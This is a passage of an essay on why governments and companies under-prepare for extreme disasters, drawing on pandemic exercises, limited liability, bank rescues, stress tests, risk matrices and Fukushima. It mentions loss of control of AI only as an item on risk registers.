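The timing makes this a weaker case than Cygnus. HHS dated its final report January 2020, and nobody could have built a domestic mask industry in the few months after the simulation. The gaps in authority and funding are harder to excuse, because HHS wrote that the exercise had "confirmed" them, which suggests that its officials already suspected them. HHS had designed the series in response to problems in the 2009 pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks. The lessons did have some use at the state level. In *How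 New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, a podcast from the research organization CNA, two people who worked on the state's response discuss how the exercise shaped it.

The US case is weakest on the second test. HHS was responsible for responding to a pandemic, but it had neither the authority over other departments nor the ready money that the job required.

### Governments that prepared better

South Korea and Taiwan had built more of what they would need for Covid-19. In 2015 a traveler brought MERS to South Korea, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. The country then added spare hospital and isolation capacity and developed a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It used these to find and isolate people with Covid-19 from January 2020. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, could also scale up testing within days and restricted international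 travel early.

Better information does not explain the difference. In 2005 Britain's Health Protection Agency recorded that countries with large SARS outbreaks had controlled them through contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation at home, without a vaccine or a rapid test. But the UK had only one confirmed case of SARS and later three of Ebola, none of which spread, and its specialist system for dangerous infections worked well for a handful of patients. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England until 2020, told the Inquiry that the agency had never planned to carry out mass testing or tracing. Hallett writes that people in East Asia believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure. South Korea had also paid for that infrastructure before it knew which disease would come next, as the third test requires.

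Both places prepared after an outbreak had hurt or frightened people there, so they are better evidence that governments learn from disasters than that governments act on predictions.

### What voters reward

Politicians have a reason to put off disaster preparation, since it costs money now and the disaster may never come. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness, which gave presidents an electoral incentive to favor relief. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

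Voters who reward relief more than preparation need not be foolish. They can see a relief payment but not a flood that was prevented, and they may be unable to tell useful preparation from waste. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) examined the reward for relief in Germany after the Elbe flood of 2002. The governing party gained about seven percentage points in the affected areas that year, and about a quarter of that gain remained at the next election in 2005. Voters remembered the relief for longer than the word "myopic" implies. If anything, this makes relief more attractive to a government, and it does not show that preparation wins votes.

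The same incentive is a less certain explanation for the British failure. Healy and Malhotra studied natural disasters such as storms and floods, which hit some counties and not others, while a pandemic reaches everyone. The officials and ministers who testified to the Inquiry talked about workload and staffing, and would have had little reason to mention votes. The incentive fits what they did, but the Inquiry's evidence does not show that it caused the failure.

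### Ecosystem collapse and AI

Governments have also begun to name disasters that have no recent precedent. In January 2026 the UK government published a national security assessment of global biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse, which treats the failure of major ecosystems abroad as a threat to Britain's security and food supply. The assessment identifies and analyzes the danger, but other sources are needed to establish whether anyone has a budget or a rehearsed response for it.

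Loss of control of AI is at a similar stage. The UK science department's AI risk register already lists it. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required an assessment of several extreme threats. RAND, a research organization, published the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. It covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The result on the third and fourth tests is "not shown" for both countries.

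The pandemic case suggests that how severe a scenario planners assume matters as much as whether they list it. British officials had listed new infectious diseases for years, but they assumed 200 deaths and prepared for roughly that. An entry for loss of control could likewise cover only the mild forms. In its written answer about the science department's register, the government did not say how severe the register's scenarios are.

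## Why would an organization ignore a loss larger than itself?

The British government left its preparations for a severe pandemic unfinished, even though it would have borne much of the cost. A company has even less reason to prepare for a civilization-scale outcome, because most of the damage would fall on other people and the company can't lose more than it owns, however bad the disaster is.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how a company's decisions change when it could not pay what a court might order it to pay. Lawyers call such a person or company judgment proof. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to be careful than if the harm had been $30,000.

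### The company's sum

Suppose a company has assets of W after paying its ordinary debts, and that over the period of its strategic plan there is a probability p that it causes harm of L. Suppose also that a court would hold it liable for all of the harm. The company would pay L if it could, and otherwise everything it has, so its expected loss is

p × (the smaller of L and W).

If a disaster has probability p and causes damage L, the expected harm to everyone is p × L. The company's own expected loss is the same as long as it can pay for the damage. Once L exceeds W, the most the company can pay, its expected loss stays at p × W, while the expected harm to everyone keeps growing with L.

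Suppose a company with $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the company can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $100 million. A measure that would remove the risk for $500 million is worth it for society, because it costs a twentieth of the expected harm it prevents. The company refuses because the measure costs five times its own expected loss.

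Changing the size of the disaster, with everything else the same, gives these results:

| Harm if it happens | Expected harm to everyone | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $100 million |

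The measure is worth its price to society once the harm exceeds $50 billion. The company refuses it in every row of the table, and its own expected loss stays the same below the second row. It would pay if the chance of disaster rose above 5%. A company with more than $50 billion to lose would pay even at the current probability. Very large companies are therefore less prone to this problem, but they still have it. A company with $100 billion to lose would spend at most $1 billion to remove a risk that costs society $10 billion in expectation.

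For the same reason, a manager who thinks only of the company's money would gain nothing from studying how bad the disaster could be. Learning that the harm would be $10 trillion rather than $100 billion could not change the company's decision. Mentioning the danger in an annual report, however, costs almost nothing and may help in court. A company that reasons this way would pass the first of the four tests, because it names the outcome, but fail the third, because the outcome would change no decision.

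Most precautions reduce a risk by degrees. In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, so a company should add precautions until the last dollar spent prevents only a dollar of expected harm. A company that cannot pay for all the harm stops earlier, when the last dollar prevents only a dollar of its own expected loss. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all. Limited assets also distort the decision whether to start a dangerous activity. In Shavell's example, an electric utility worth $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility cannot lose more than it has.

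A company's incentive to take care depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays nothing if it took the care the law required, so it has more reason to take that care. Suppose the law required the $500 million measure, but the measure only halved the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the measure would save a company money only if the company had more than $100 billion to lose. Under negligence, the threshold would be $50 billion, because taking the measure would remove all of the company's expected liability instead of half. The company with $10 billion would refuse the measure under either rule.

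Insurance doesn't solve this problem if companies can choose not to buy it. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover against a 1% risk would be $10 billion, which is everything the company in the example owns. Of that premium, 99% would pay for losses that the company would otherwise leave to its victims.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found this behavior among oil and gas companies in Texas. A 2001 law required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers set premiums based on each driller's safety history and ability to pay, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Small drillers changed the most, as expected if they had been relying on bankruptcy to escape the cost of pollution. Their environmental record improved substantially and they produced less, while most of the lost production moved to larger companies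 with better records. This is good evidence that companies respond to the limit on what they can lose, but it concerns ordinary pollution, where insurers can use past accidents to set premiums.

Shavell's model is about companies that cause harm, but the same limit on losses applies to companies that don't. An airline does not cause a pandemic, and no court would make it pay for one, but its shareholders can still lose only what they have invested. When the airline decides how much cash to hold in case of a pandemic, it compares the cost of holding the cash with p × W at most, regardless of how many people would die.

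### Expecting a rescue

A company may not even expect to lose W. If the government would step in to save it, and its owners would keep their money, the expected loss shrinks to

p × (1 − r) × W,

where r is the chance of such a rescue. With r at 80%, the company in the example expects to lose $20 million instead of $100 million. It would now turn down a $50 million measure that it would otherwise have bought.

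Real rescues often protect lenders but leave shareholders with little. Protecting lenders still affects the company's choice, because lenders charge more interest when they fear losing their money. Suppose the company has also borrowed $60 billion, all of which its lenders would lose in the disaster. They would want about $600 million in extra interest to cover a 1% chance of that. If the company could show them that it had removed the risk, it would save the $600 million as well as its own expected loss of $100 million, so the $500 million measure would be worth buying. If the lenders are sure that the state will repay them, they charge nothing extra, so the measure would save the company only the $100 million and it would refuse to buy it.

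The Bank of England paper *Estimating the extent of the too big to fail problem* (2015) describes this effect in banking. When lenders expect a rescue, a large bank can borrow at artificially low rates that hardly depend on how much risk it takes, so it has an incentive to take too much. Even without a rescue, lenders can reward a precaution only if they can tell that the bank has taken it. Shavell makes the same point about insurers, who may be able to check that a plant has installed a safety device but not how well it trains its operators.

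A government could not restore the incentive by promising never to rescue anyone, because banks would not believe it. *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), by Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, explains that if letting a bank fail would bring down the financial system, the government will want to save it when the time comes, whatever it promised beforehand. The banks that could do the most damage by failing therefore have the weakest reason to guard against failure.

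### Failing together

The chance of a rescue also depends on how many others are in trouble. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer modeled a regulator deciding what to do with failed banks. If only a few have failed, healthy banks can buy them and the regulator can stay out, but if many fail at once, the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have an incentive to make the same investments as their rivals, which raises the chance that they fail together. The incentive is stronger for small banks.

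A companion paper, *Cash in the market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, explains why the regulator gives in. When many banks are for sale, the survivors don't have enough cash to buy them all. Prices fall until some banks go to investors who have the money but are worse at running them, and a rescue avoids that waste.

Suppose the company in the example has a 10% chance of rescue if it fails alone and a 90% chance if its whole industry fails with it. A 1% risk of failing alone then costs it $90 million in expectation, while a 1% risk of failing with its industry costs it $10 million. It would give up as much as $80 million to exchange the first risk for the second.

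This matters for civilization-scale outcomes because they make companies fail together. A fraud or a fire can ruin one company while its competitors carry on, but a pandemic or a financial collapse ruins many at once, which is when governments are under the most pressure to help. With these invented figures, managers who thought only of the company's money would worry nine times as much about a ruinous fraud as about an equally likely and equally ruinous pandemic. Their strategic plan could cover dangers to the company alone thoroughly and include almost nothing on the dangers it shares with everyone.

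The argument is strongest for banks, because regulators routinely decide what happens when one fails. A software company or a hotel group has less reason to expect a rescue. A disaster could also be so large that no government could rescue anyone, but the company would still lose no more than W.

### The banker at the seminar

Haldane had heard a banker give much the same account in person. A few years before the financial crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, began holding seminars with financial firms about stress tests, in which a bank estimates what it would lose in bad conditions. At the first meeting, the officials asked which conditions the firms routinely tested. These were very mild, and the officials asked why.

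Haldane had two explanations in mind: disaster myopia, which is the tendency to underestimate the risk of a rare disaster more as time passes since the last one, and the difficulty banks had in tracing how trouble elsewhere in the system would reach them. One of those present offered a simpler reason, which was that no individual or team at a bank had anything to gain from testing severe conditions and reporting the results to management. In a shock that severe, they would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to save the bank anyway.

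The other bankers looked at their shoes. The officials were aghast and wondered whether banks expected the state to pay for their mistakes. Several governments had done so by the time Haldane told the story in February 2009, and he called the unnamed banker "spot-on".

The banker's second reason is expected rescue, while the first applies the limit on losses to a single employee. A risk analyst can lose a bonus and a job, which is a tiny fraction of what the bank can lose, just as the bank's assets are a tiny fraction of what society can lose. In a severe crash, the analyst would lose both whether or not the bank had run a stress test, unless the test had persuaded management to change course. Management seldom listens in good years. Haldane described decisions inside banks as an arm-wrestle between risk managers and the people making the profits, which becomes one-sided when returns are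 high and risks look low.

One anecdote that an official told after the event cannot show how most bankers thought. The others may have been embarrassed because they agreed, or only because their colleague was so blunt. Haldane's second observation does not depend on interpreting their reaction. When the authorities later asked banks to estimate the effect of a severe economic downturn, some replied that they ran such an exercise only once a year, for the regulator, and that a new one would take months. That is too slow to guide decisions in a crisis. Haldane concluded that banks had been using stress tests to manage their regulators, a practice he called "regulatory camouflage".

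### Chief executives who kept their shares

If poor incentives caused the crisis, the banks whose chief executives had the most of their own money at stake should have been the most careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 American banks and other lenders. They calculated how many dollars each chief executive's shares and options at the end of 2006 would gain in value if the share price rose by 1%, then compared that figure with the bank's stock return from July 2007 to December 2008.

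The chief executives had a lot to lose. The median holding was worth about $36 million, and the typical chief executive held more than eight times a year's pay in the bank's shares and options. Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $911.5 million. Yet banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse. After adjusting for the bank's size and earlier performance, a stake one standard deviation larger went with a stock return 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and options, which critics had blamed for the crisis, showed no reliable connection with poor returns. The link between stakes and returns is less certain than it looks because it depends on measuring stakes in dollars. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz instead used the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

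Fahlenbrach and Stulz also checked whether chief executives had sold their shares or protected themselves against a fall in the price before the crash. More than three-quarters reported no sales of shares in 2007 and 2008, and they found no record of protective transactions. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares, and the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think it plausible that the executives took risks they mistakenly believed were good for shareholders.

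Critics replied that the final loss is the wrong thing to count. Fuld had received $62 million in cash bonuses and sold $471 million of stock before the collapse, according to The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009). On those figures, the risky strategy had made Fuld rich even after the remaining shares became worthless. Bhagat and Bolton's *Bank Executive Compensation and Capital Requirements Reform* (2011) took up the same objection, using the 14 largest US financial institutions from 2000 to 2008. The chief executives were 30 times more likely to sell their bank's stock than to buy it, and their earnings over the period exceeded their 2008 losses on shares by $649 million, according to *Another CEO scandal* in Maclean's.

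The ratio of sales to purchases is weak evidence, because people who receive much of their pay in shares will naturally sell more than they buy. The $649 million is stronger evidence that a chief executive could gain overall from a strategy that ended in disaster, though it doesn't show that anyone planned this.

Shavell's argument is consistent with both sides' numbers. Fahlenbrach and Stulz asked whether chief executives shared their shareholders' interests, and found that they largely did. But shareholders can lose no more than W, so a chief executive who served them perfectly would ignore any harm beyond that point and count on the same rescue. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also cite research showing that shareholders can gain from extra risk when the government insures the bank's deposits at a price that doesn't reflect the risk. Tying managers' pay more closely to the share price would therefore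 do little for the public, and might leave it worse off.

The chief executives' decision to keep their shares is better evidence of what they believed. It suggests they did not think a crash was probable, but they could still have thought it had a 1% chance, because a 99% chance of further gains is a good reason to hold on.

### The managers who bought second homes

Chief executives may have been too remote from the mortgage business to see the trouble coming. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied managers below that level, who bought, sold and priced bonds made from home loans. They looked at the homes these managers bought with their own money. Managers earned no bonus for buying themselves an overpriced house, so their purchases should show what they expected house prices to do.

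"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace every home owned since 2000 by 400 mortgage managers, drawn from the attendance list of their industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. It did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. If the mortgage managers knew a crash was coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

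In 2005, the mortgage managers bought about 12 second homes or more expensive replacements for every 100 homeowners in their group, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. The difference from the lawyers could be due to chance. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where prices rose and fell more sharply, than around New York. The managers sold no more homes than the others before prices peaked. They sold slightly more in 2007 and 2008, but mainly when they had lost their jobs.

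The managers also did worse than the analysts on their own housing investments. Cheng and colleagues estimated each person's return from 2000 to 2010 on a portfolio of homes and cash, and the managers' returns were 4.5 percentage points lower. Managers at firms that sold mortgage bonds did worse than those at investors that bought them. If the sellers had knowingly passed on bad loans and protected themselves, one would expect them to have done better.

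The analysts worked for similar firms and also received bonuses, so the managers' large bonuses alone may not explain their home purchases. The managers also did not buy cheaper homes relative to their incomes, as people who expected the good years to end might have done. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the managers did not have subprime mortgages themselves, so their purchases aren't evidence of what they thought of the riskiest loans. They also acknowledge that the managers could have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show, although such bets were difficult to make.

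The study is convincing evidence that the typical manager did not expect a crash soon. Like the evidence on chief executives, it cannot show that managers thought a crash was impossible. But people who bought extra homes in the most inflated markets were probably too optimistic, in addition to having little financial incentive to be cautious.

Mistaken beliefs and bad incentives can also reinforce each other. Cheng and colleagues note that incentives may distort beliefs, though their data cannot separate the two. Haldane's seminar suggests one way this could happen. If nobody gains from running a severe test, nobody runs one, and managers can keep believing in good faith that house prices will not fall everywhere at once. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing pay may not be enough to prevent another crisis.

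### When the managers could die too

All of these calculations measure losses in money. Shavell's model values an outcome by the wealth it leaves a person with, although Shavell also mentions that fear of prison might lead people to take care when the risk to their assets would not. Managers could lose much more than money in a civilization-scale outcome, since it could kill them and their families.

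How much this matters depends on the disaster. Britain's worst case for pandemic influenza would kill a little over 1% of the population. If the annual chance of any pandemic is 3%, an average person's risk of dying this way is less than one in 2,500 per year, and an airline's cash policy would not reduce that risk. A financial collapse threatens managers' savings more than their lives. For these events, a model that includes only money probably captures most of what a manager has at stake.

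Strict loss of control of AI is different, because it includes human extinction. Suppose the 1% risk in the example were a risk of everyone dying. Directors who believed this, and that $500 million of the company's money would remove the risk, would have an overwhelming personal reason to spend it, whatever the calculated effect on W. If they still refused, limited liability could not fully explain it. They might not believe the 1% estimate, or might think another company would cause the same disaster anyway.

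## How do planning methods screen out extreme outcomes?

An extreme outcome can drop out of a plan before any manager asks what it would cost the company. Planners have many dangers to sort through, and the ways they score them, choose a time span, estimate probabilities and set assumptions all tend to give ordinary problems more weight than catastrophes. This can happen even when the planners' incentives are good.

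### Scores from one to five

Many risk registers plot likelihood and impact scores on a grid called a matrix. Planners often multiply the two scores to decide which dangers to prioritize.

Suppose a company borrows the likelihood bands of the UK's national register, in which 1 means below 0.2% and 4 means between 5% and 25%. For impact, it gives a 3 to losses between $50 million and $500 million, a 4 to losses up to $5 billion, and a 5 to anything larger. Three entries might look like this:

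| Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100 million | $10 million | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The danger in the last row has 100 times the expected loss of the one in the first row, but less than half the score. It also gets the same score as a danger that would cause a hundredth of the loss, because the impact scale stops at 5.

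Extending the scale would not be enough. If the company continued in the same tenfold steps, a $1 trillion loss would rate 7 for impact, and its total score of 7 would still be well below 12. The other fault is the multiplication. Each step on these scales stands for a fivefold or tenfold increase, so the scores behave like logarithms, and the logarithm of an expected loss is the sum of the logarithms of its chance and its size. Adding the scores on the extended scale gives 8 for the $1 trillion loss and 7 for the $100 million one, which is the right order. (The bottom of the likelihood scale has the opposite fault. A one-in-a-million chance also scores 1, so the register exaggerates it.)

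*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that these problems are general. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth. If the worst events are also the rarest, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random.

For example, suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 rates as medium because one of the two is high, but multiplying them gives a risk of only 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 rates as low because neither is high, yet its risk is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium carries less risk than every hazard rated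 low.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a risk matrix on 12 infections that Canadian patients could have caught from blood transfusions. The worst infections were the rarest, and the "low" category alone covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix still put the largest real risk in a higher category than the smaller ones. It got the order wrong only after they added invented data points, drawn from a curve fitted to the real ones. They support keeping matrices as long as planners use them to inform decisions rather than make them.

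The blood data are an easy test, though. Blood services had already worked hard to reduce the most serious infections, so no entry rated as high risk. The frequency scale also went down to one in a million, while the UK register's bottom category covers everything below one in 500.

### Three years or thirty

If a disaster has the same probability p every year, the chance of at least one in n years is

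1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 3% chance of happening within three years and a 26% chance within thirty. A manager with a three-year plan can reasonably call it unlikely. Ten such managers in a row could each do the same, but there is about a one in four chance that at least one of them will face the disaster. British officials gave a pandemic a 3% annual chance, which comes to about 9% over three years and 60% over thirty.

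A plan's time span also affects how valuable a precaution seems. Suppose a company could spend $20 million on a flood wall that would last thirty years. The wall would stop a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost the company $150 million, so it would save an average of $1.5 million a year. That is $45 million over the wall's life but only $4.5 million over a three-year plan, so a company that counts only the savings within its plan will not build the wall.

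A high discount rate can have the same effect. Companies normally count future money as worth less than money today. The wall is still a good investment at a discount rate of 5% a year, which makes its savings worth about $23 million now, but not at 10%, which makes them worth about $14 million.

Planners have a reason to keep their horizons short, since many threats, such as the malicious acts on the UK register, change too fast for anyone to forecast them decades ahead. But rapid change calls for frequent new estimates, and it does not make a wall built to last thirty years less useful in its twentieth year.

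### Twenty-five quiet years

Planners usually estimate a rare event's probability from the past, often the recent past, so their estimates fall in quiet times, a bias known as disaster myopia. Haldane describes a rule of thumb that makes this worse, which is to treat a probability as zero once it seems small enough. Rounding to zero does more harm than a low estimate, because a planner who thinks a 1% risk is 0.5% will undervalue a precaution by half, while one who thinks it is zero will see no value in any precaution, however large the loss.

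A model can contain the same error if its data come from a calm period. The UK regulator required banks to simulate the kind of stress that comes once in 25 years. In the 25 years to 2007, the worst fall in UK output was 1.4%. From 1857 to 2007, the average 1-in-25-year fall was 3.8%. A bank that relied on the recent record would have tested itself against a recession little more than a third as deep as that average.

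The error from relying on a short record grows with the size of the disaster. Haldane imagined someone who in mid-2007 sold insurance against a fall in UK share prices and set the premium using only the previous ten years of returns. If the longer record was the better guide, the seller would have charged about 45% too little for insurance against any fall, and nearly 90% too little for insurance against a fall of more than half.

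The absence of an event from past records is also weaker evidence of a low probability than it seems. An event with a 1% annual chance will not occur in 78% of 25-year periods, so a planner who finds no example in the last 25 years has learned little about whether the chance is 1% or far lower.

Banks had some reason to prefer recent data. The long record includes two world wars and an economy very different from today's, and Haldane concedes that a low estimate starts to look rational after enough calm years. But a planner who is unsure which record to trust should give some weight to both. If the recent record implies a 0.1% annual chance of a deep recession and the long record implies 4%, a planner who sees a one-in-four chance that the long record is the better guide should plan on about 1%, ten times the recent figure.

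### The wave at Fukushima

Planners make some assumptions before they score or estimate anything, such as the largest earthquake a fault can produce, so they never score an outcome beyond that limit.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the direct causes were all foreseeable (*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, 2012).

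TEPCO had estimated the height of a possible tsunami several times. The figures below come from the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | The tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | A new method from Japan's society of civil engineers | 5.7 m |
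| 2008 | TEPCO's trial calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake nearby | Up to 10.2 m, reaching 15.7 m on land |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 15.5 m on land |

The company acted on the lower estimates. It raised the plant's seawater pumps after 2002 and again after 2009. It responded to the 2008 calculation by asking for more research, and the civil engineers expected to publish a new method in 2013.

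TEPCO's staff later said there was no record of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 off Fukushima, and that neither the civil engineers nor government agencies believed a large tsunami could start there. Yet the 2008 calculation had used a government research body's conclusion that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench. The civil engineers' method relied on earthquakes in the historical record, so it produced low estimates where no large ones had been recorded. The official hazard map had a similar limit. It divided northeastern Japan into five zones, and its makers did not consider that one earthquake might rupture several of them, as happened in 2011.

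The National Research Council found TEPCO's lack of urgency about tsunamis "puzzling", because the company had responded promptly to other dangers. After an earthquake at another of its plants in 2007, TEPCO added an earthquake-resistant emergency center at Fukushima Daiichi and a fire suppression system that could also pump water into the reactors. Both helped in 2011. Protection against a 10-meter wave might have meant rebuilding the harbor front, but TEPCO could also have moved generators and batteries uphill or sealed building doors. These steps might not have stopped the flooding, but they could have given the operators more time.

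Japanese courts have judged the company's managers less harshly than the Diet commission did. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, agreeing with lower courts that the accident was unpredictable (The Japan Times, 2025). Three months later the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former executives to pay 13 trillion yen, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The High Court found that the government's earthquake assessment had not given managers enough grounds to prepare for so large a tsunami. But the courts were deciding whether to punish individuals or make them pay damages for failing to act, which takes much more evidence than a planner needs to justify moving a generator.

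The operators could also have prepared for a long loss of power without predicting its cause. But a national design guideline from 1990 required plants to withstand only a short loss of the alternating current that runs the cooling pumps. A note added that "no particular considerations are necessary" for a long loss, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the emergency supply, according to The Japan Times (2011).

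When officials discussed revising the guideline in 1992, the secretariat of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission asked the power companies to explain in writing why nobody needed to plan for blackouts of more than 30 minutes (The Japan Times, 2012). TEPCO, which would have had to pay for protection against long blackouts, replied that plants were safe enough if properly run, and the commission's working group included TEPCO's text in its report. NAIIC describes a similar request but attributes it to a different regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency.

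Plans for severe accidents covered internal causes such as operator error but left out earthquakes and tsunamis. The law was based on the assumption that natural disasters would be no worse than earlier ones. At TEPCO's central risk meetings, managers discussed the loss of public trust and the possibility that reactors would run for fewer hours, but they never listed a severe accident as a risk. The company explained that nuclear safety was the job of the department at the plant. That division of work is sensible in itself, but it meant that managers at these meetings did not discuss the worst thing that could happen to the company.

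### Blast without fire

Planners can also miss part of a disaster they study closely. For more than half a century, US nuclear war planners calculated how far away a weapon's blast would destroy buildings but left out fire damage. In *Whole World on Fire*, Lynn Eden estimates that a nuclear firestorm would reach two to five times as far as the blast damage, according to Stanford FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*. A fire that spread equally in all directions would then cover 4 to 25 times the area.

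Eden traces the omission of fire damage to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing, in which a bomb destroys a chosen target by blast. In the Belfer Center's summary of the argument, the Air Force funded research on blast and became very good at predicting it, but for many years developed no comparable knowledge of fire. Planners kept focusing on blast even after the fires at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Atomic Archive's review of Eden's book, *Whole World on Fire*. They nearly added fire to their calculations in the early 1990s.

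A reviewer in Physics Today objected that nobody could reliably calculate the damage from mass fires until the 1980s. That is a good defense of the early planners but a weaker one of the later planners. If Eden is right that planners invested in the effect they already knew how to measure, they were also partly responsible for the lack of a method.

Because the planners underestimated the damage, they concluded that they needed more warheads than necessary, and Eden argues that the United States built far too many as a result. Omitting an effect can lead planners to prepare too much in one way as well as too little in another.

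### A meltdown on the list

A planner can avoid all these mistakes, put an extreme scenario on the list, and still change nothing. In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers forecast the losses on a pool of subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) under five assumptions about house prices. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) reproduced the forecasts in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*:

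| House prices | Probability | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Slow to a 5% annual rise | 50% | 5.6% |
| Stay flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| "Meltdown": fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts understood that falling prices would be disastrous for these loans, and in their meltdown scenario they predicted three times the losses of their central case. But they gave that scenario a probability of only 5%. The probability-weighted average loss across the five forecasts is 6.0%. Without the meltdown it would be 5.4%, so an investor who looked only at the average would hardly notice the worst case.

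The average outcome is a poor guide for a company that has borrowed heavily. Haldane mentions financial firms with more than $20 of assets for every dollar of their own capital. A firm like that fails if its assets lose 5% of their value, so it needs to know what would happen in the worst case, even if it is unlikely.

The meltdown scenario was also too mild. Its three annual falls of 5% total about 14%, but US house prices went on to fall by more than a quarter. The low probability fits the behavior of the mortgage managers who were buying second homes that same year. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, but the analysts had written for investors, and their table does not show what Lehman's own executives believed or planned. The table passes the first of the four tests because it names the outcome, but it provides no evidence on the other three.

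After the crisis, regulators began to require much harsher scenarios, but a harsh scenario can still produce a mild result. The economist David Aikman examines the Bank of England's 2021 stress test in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026). The Bank assumed a fall in global growth of about seven standard deviations, comparable to the collapse of 2020, but no major UK bank fell below its required capital in the test. An estimate based on share prices at the time suggested that the banks would be £50 billion to £60 billion short of capital in a severe market fall.

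Aikman blames the models used to estimate bank losses in a recession. Many use data from fairly calm periods, or from crises in which governments stepped in to help. The tests also generally assume that banks can still borrow and know when the downturn will end. Aikman considers and rejects another explanation, that banks have simply become very strong. They do hold more capital than in 2007, and the share-price estimate used a different scenario, so not all of the gap between the two results is error. But in 2020 central banks had to intervene on a huge scale to keep markets working, and a test that assumes working markets cannot show what would happen without that help.

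### Why planners need cut-offs

Defenders of these methods reply that nobody can prepare for every conceivable disaster, and that each new scenario takes time from people who are already busy. The British emergencies unit gave this reason for working with a single influenza scenario. Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. If experts can't tell whether a risk is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, a register ranked by expected loss may put the least reliable estimate at the top. A simple matrix at least gives doctors, accountants and engineers a common way to compare dangers. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, this is one of the things Britain's health service asks of a matrix.

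This is a good argument for having a cut-off, but not for the ones used in these cases. A 3% annual chance of a pandemic is not remote, and neither is a 5% chance of a housing crash. A cut-off based only on likelihood also ignores the size of the loss and the cost of reducing it. The National Research Council notes that by 2001 geologists had suggested very large tsunamis might strike Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years. That is roughly 0.1% a year, which many planners would round down to zero. Over forty years of running a nuclear plant, the chance is about 4%, and some of the precautions would have cost little more than sealing the doors and putting the generators on higher ground.

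## When a catastrophe does get a plan, can the plan work?

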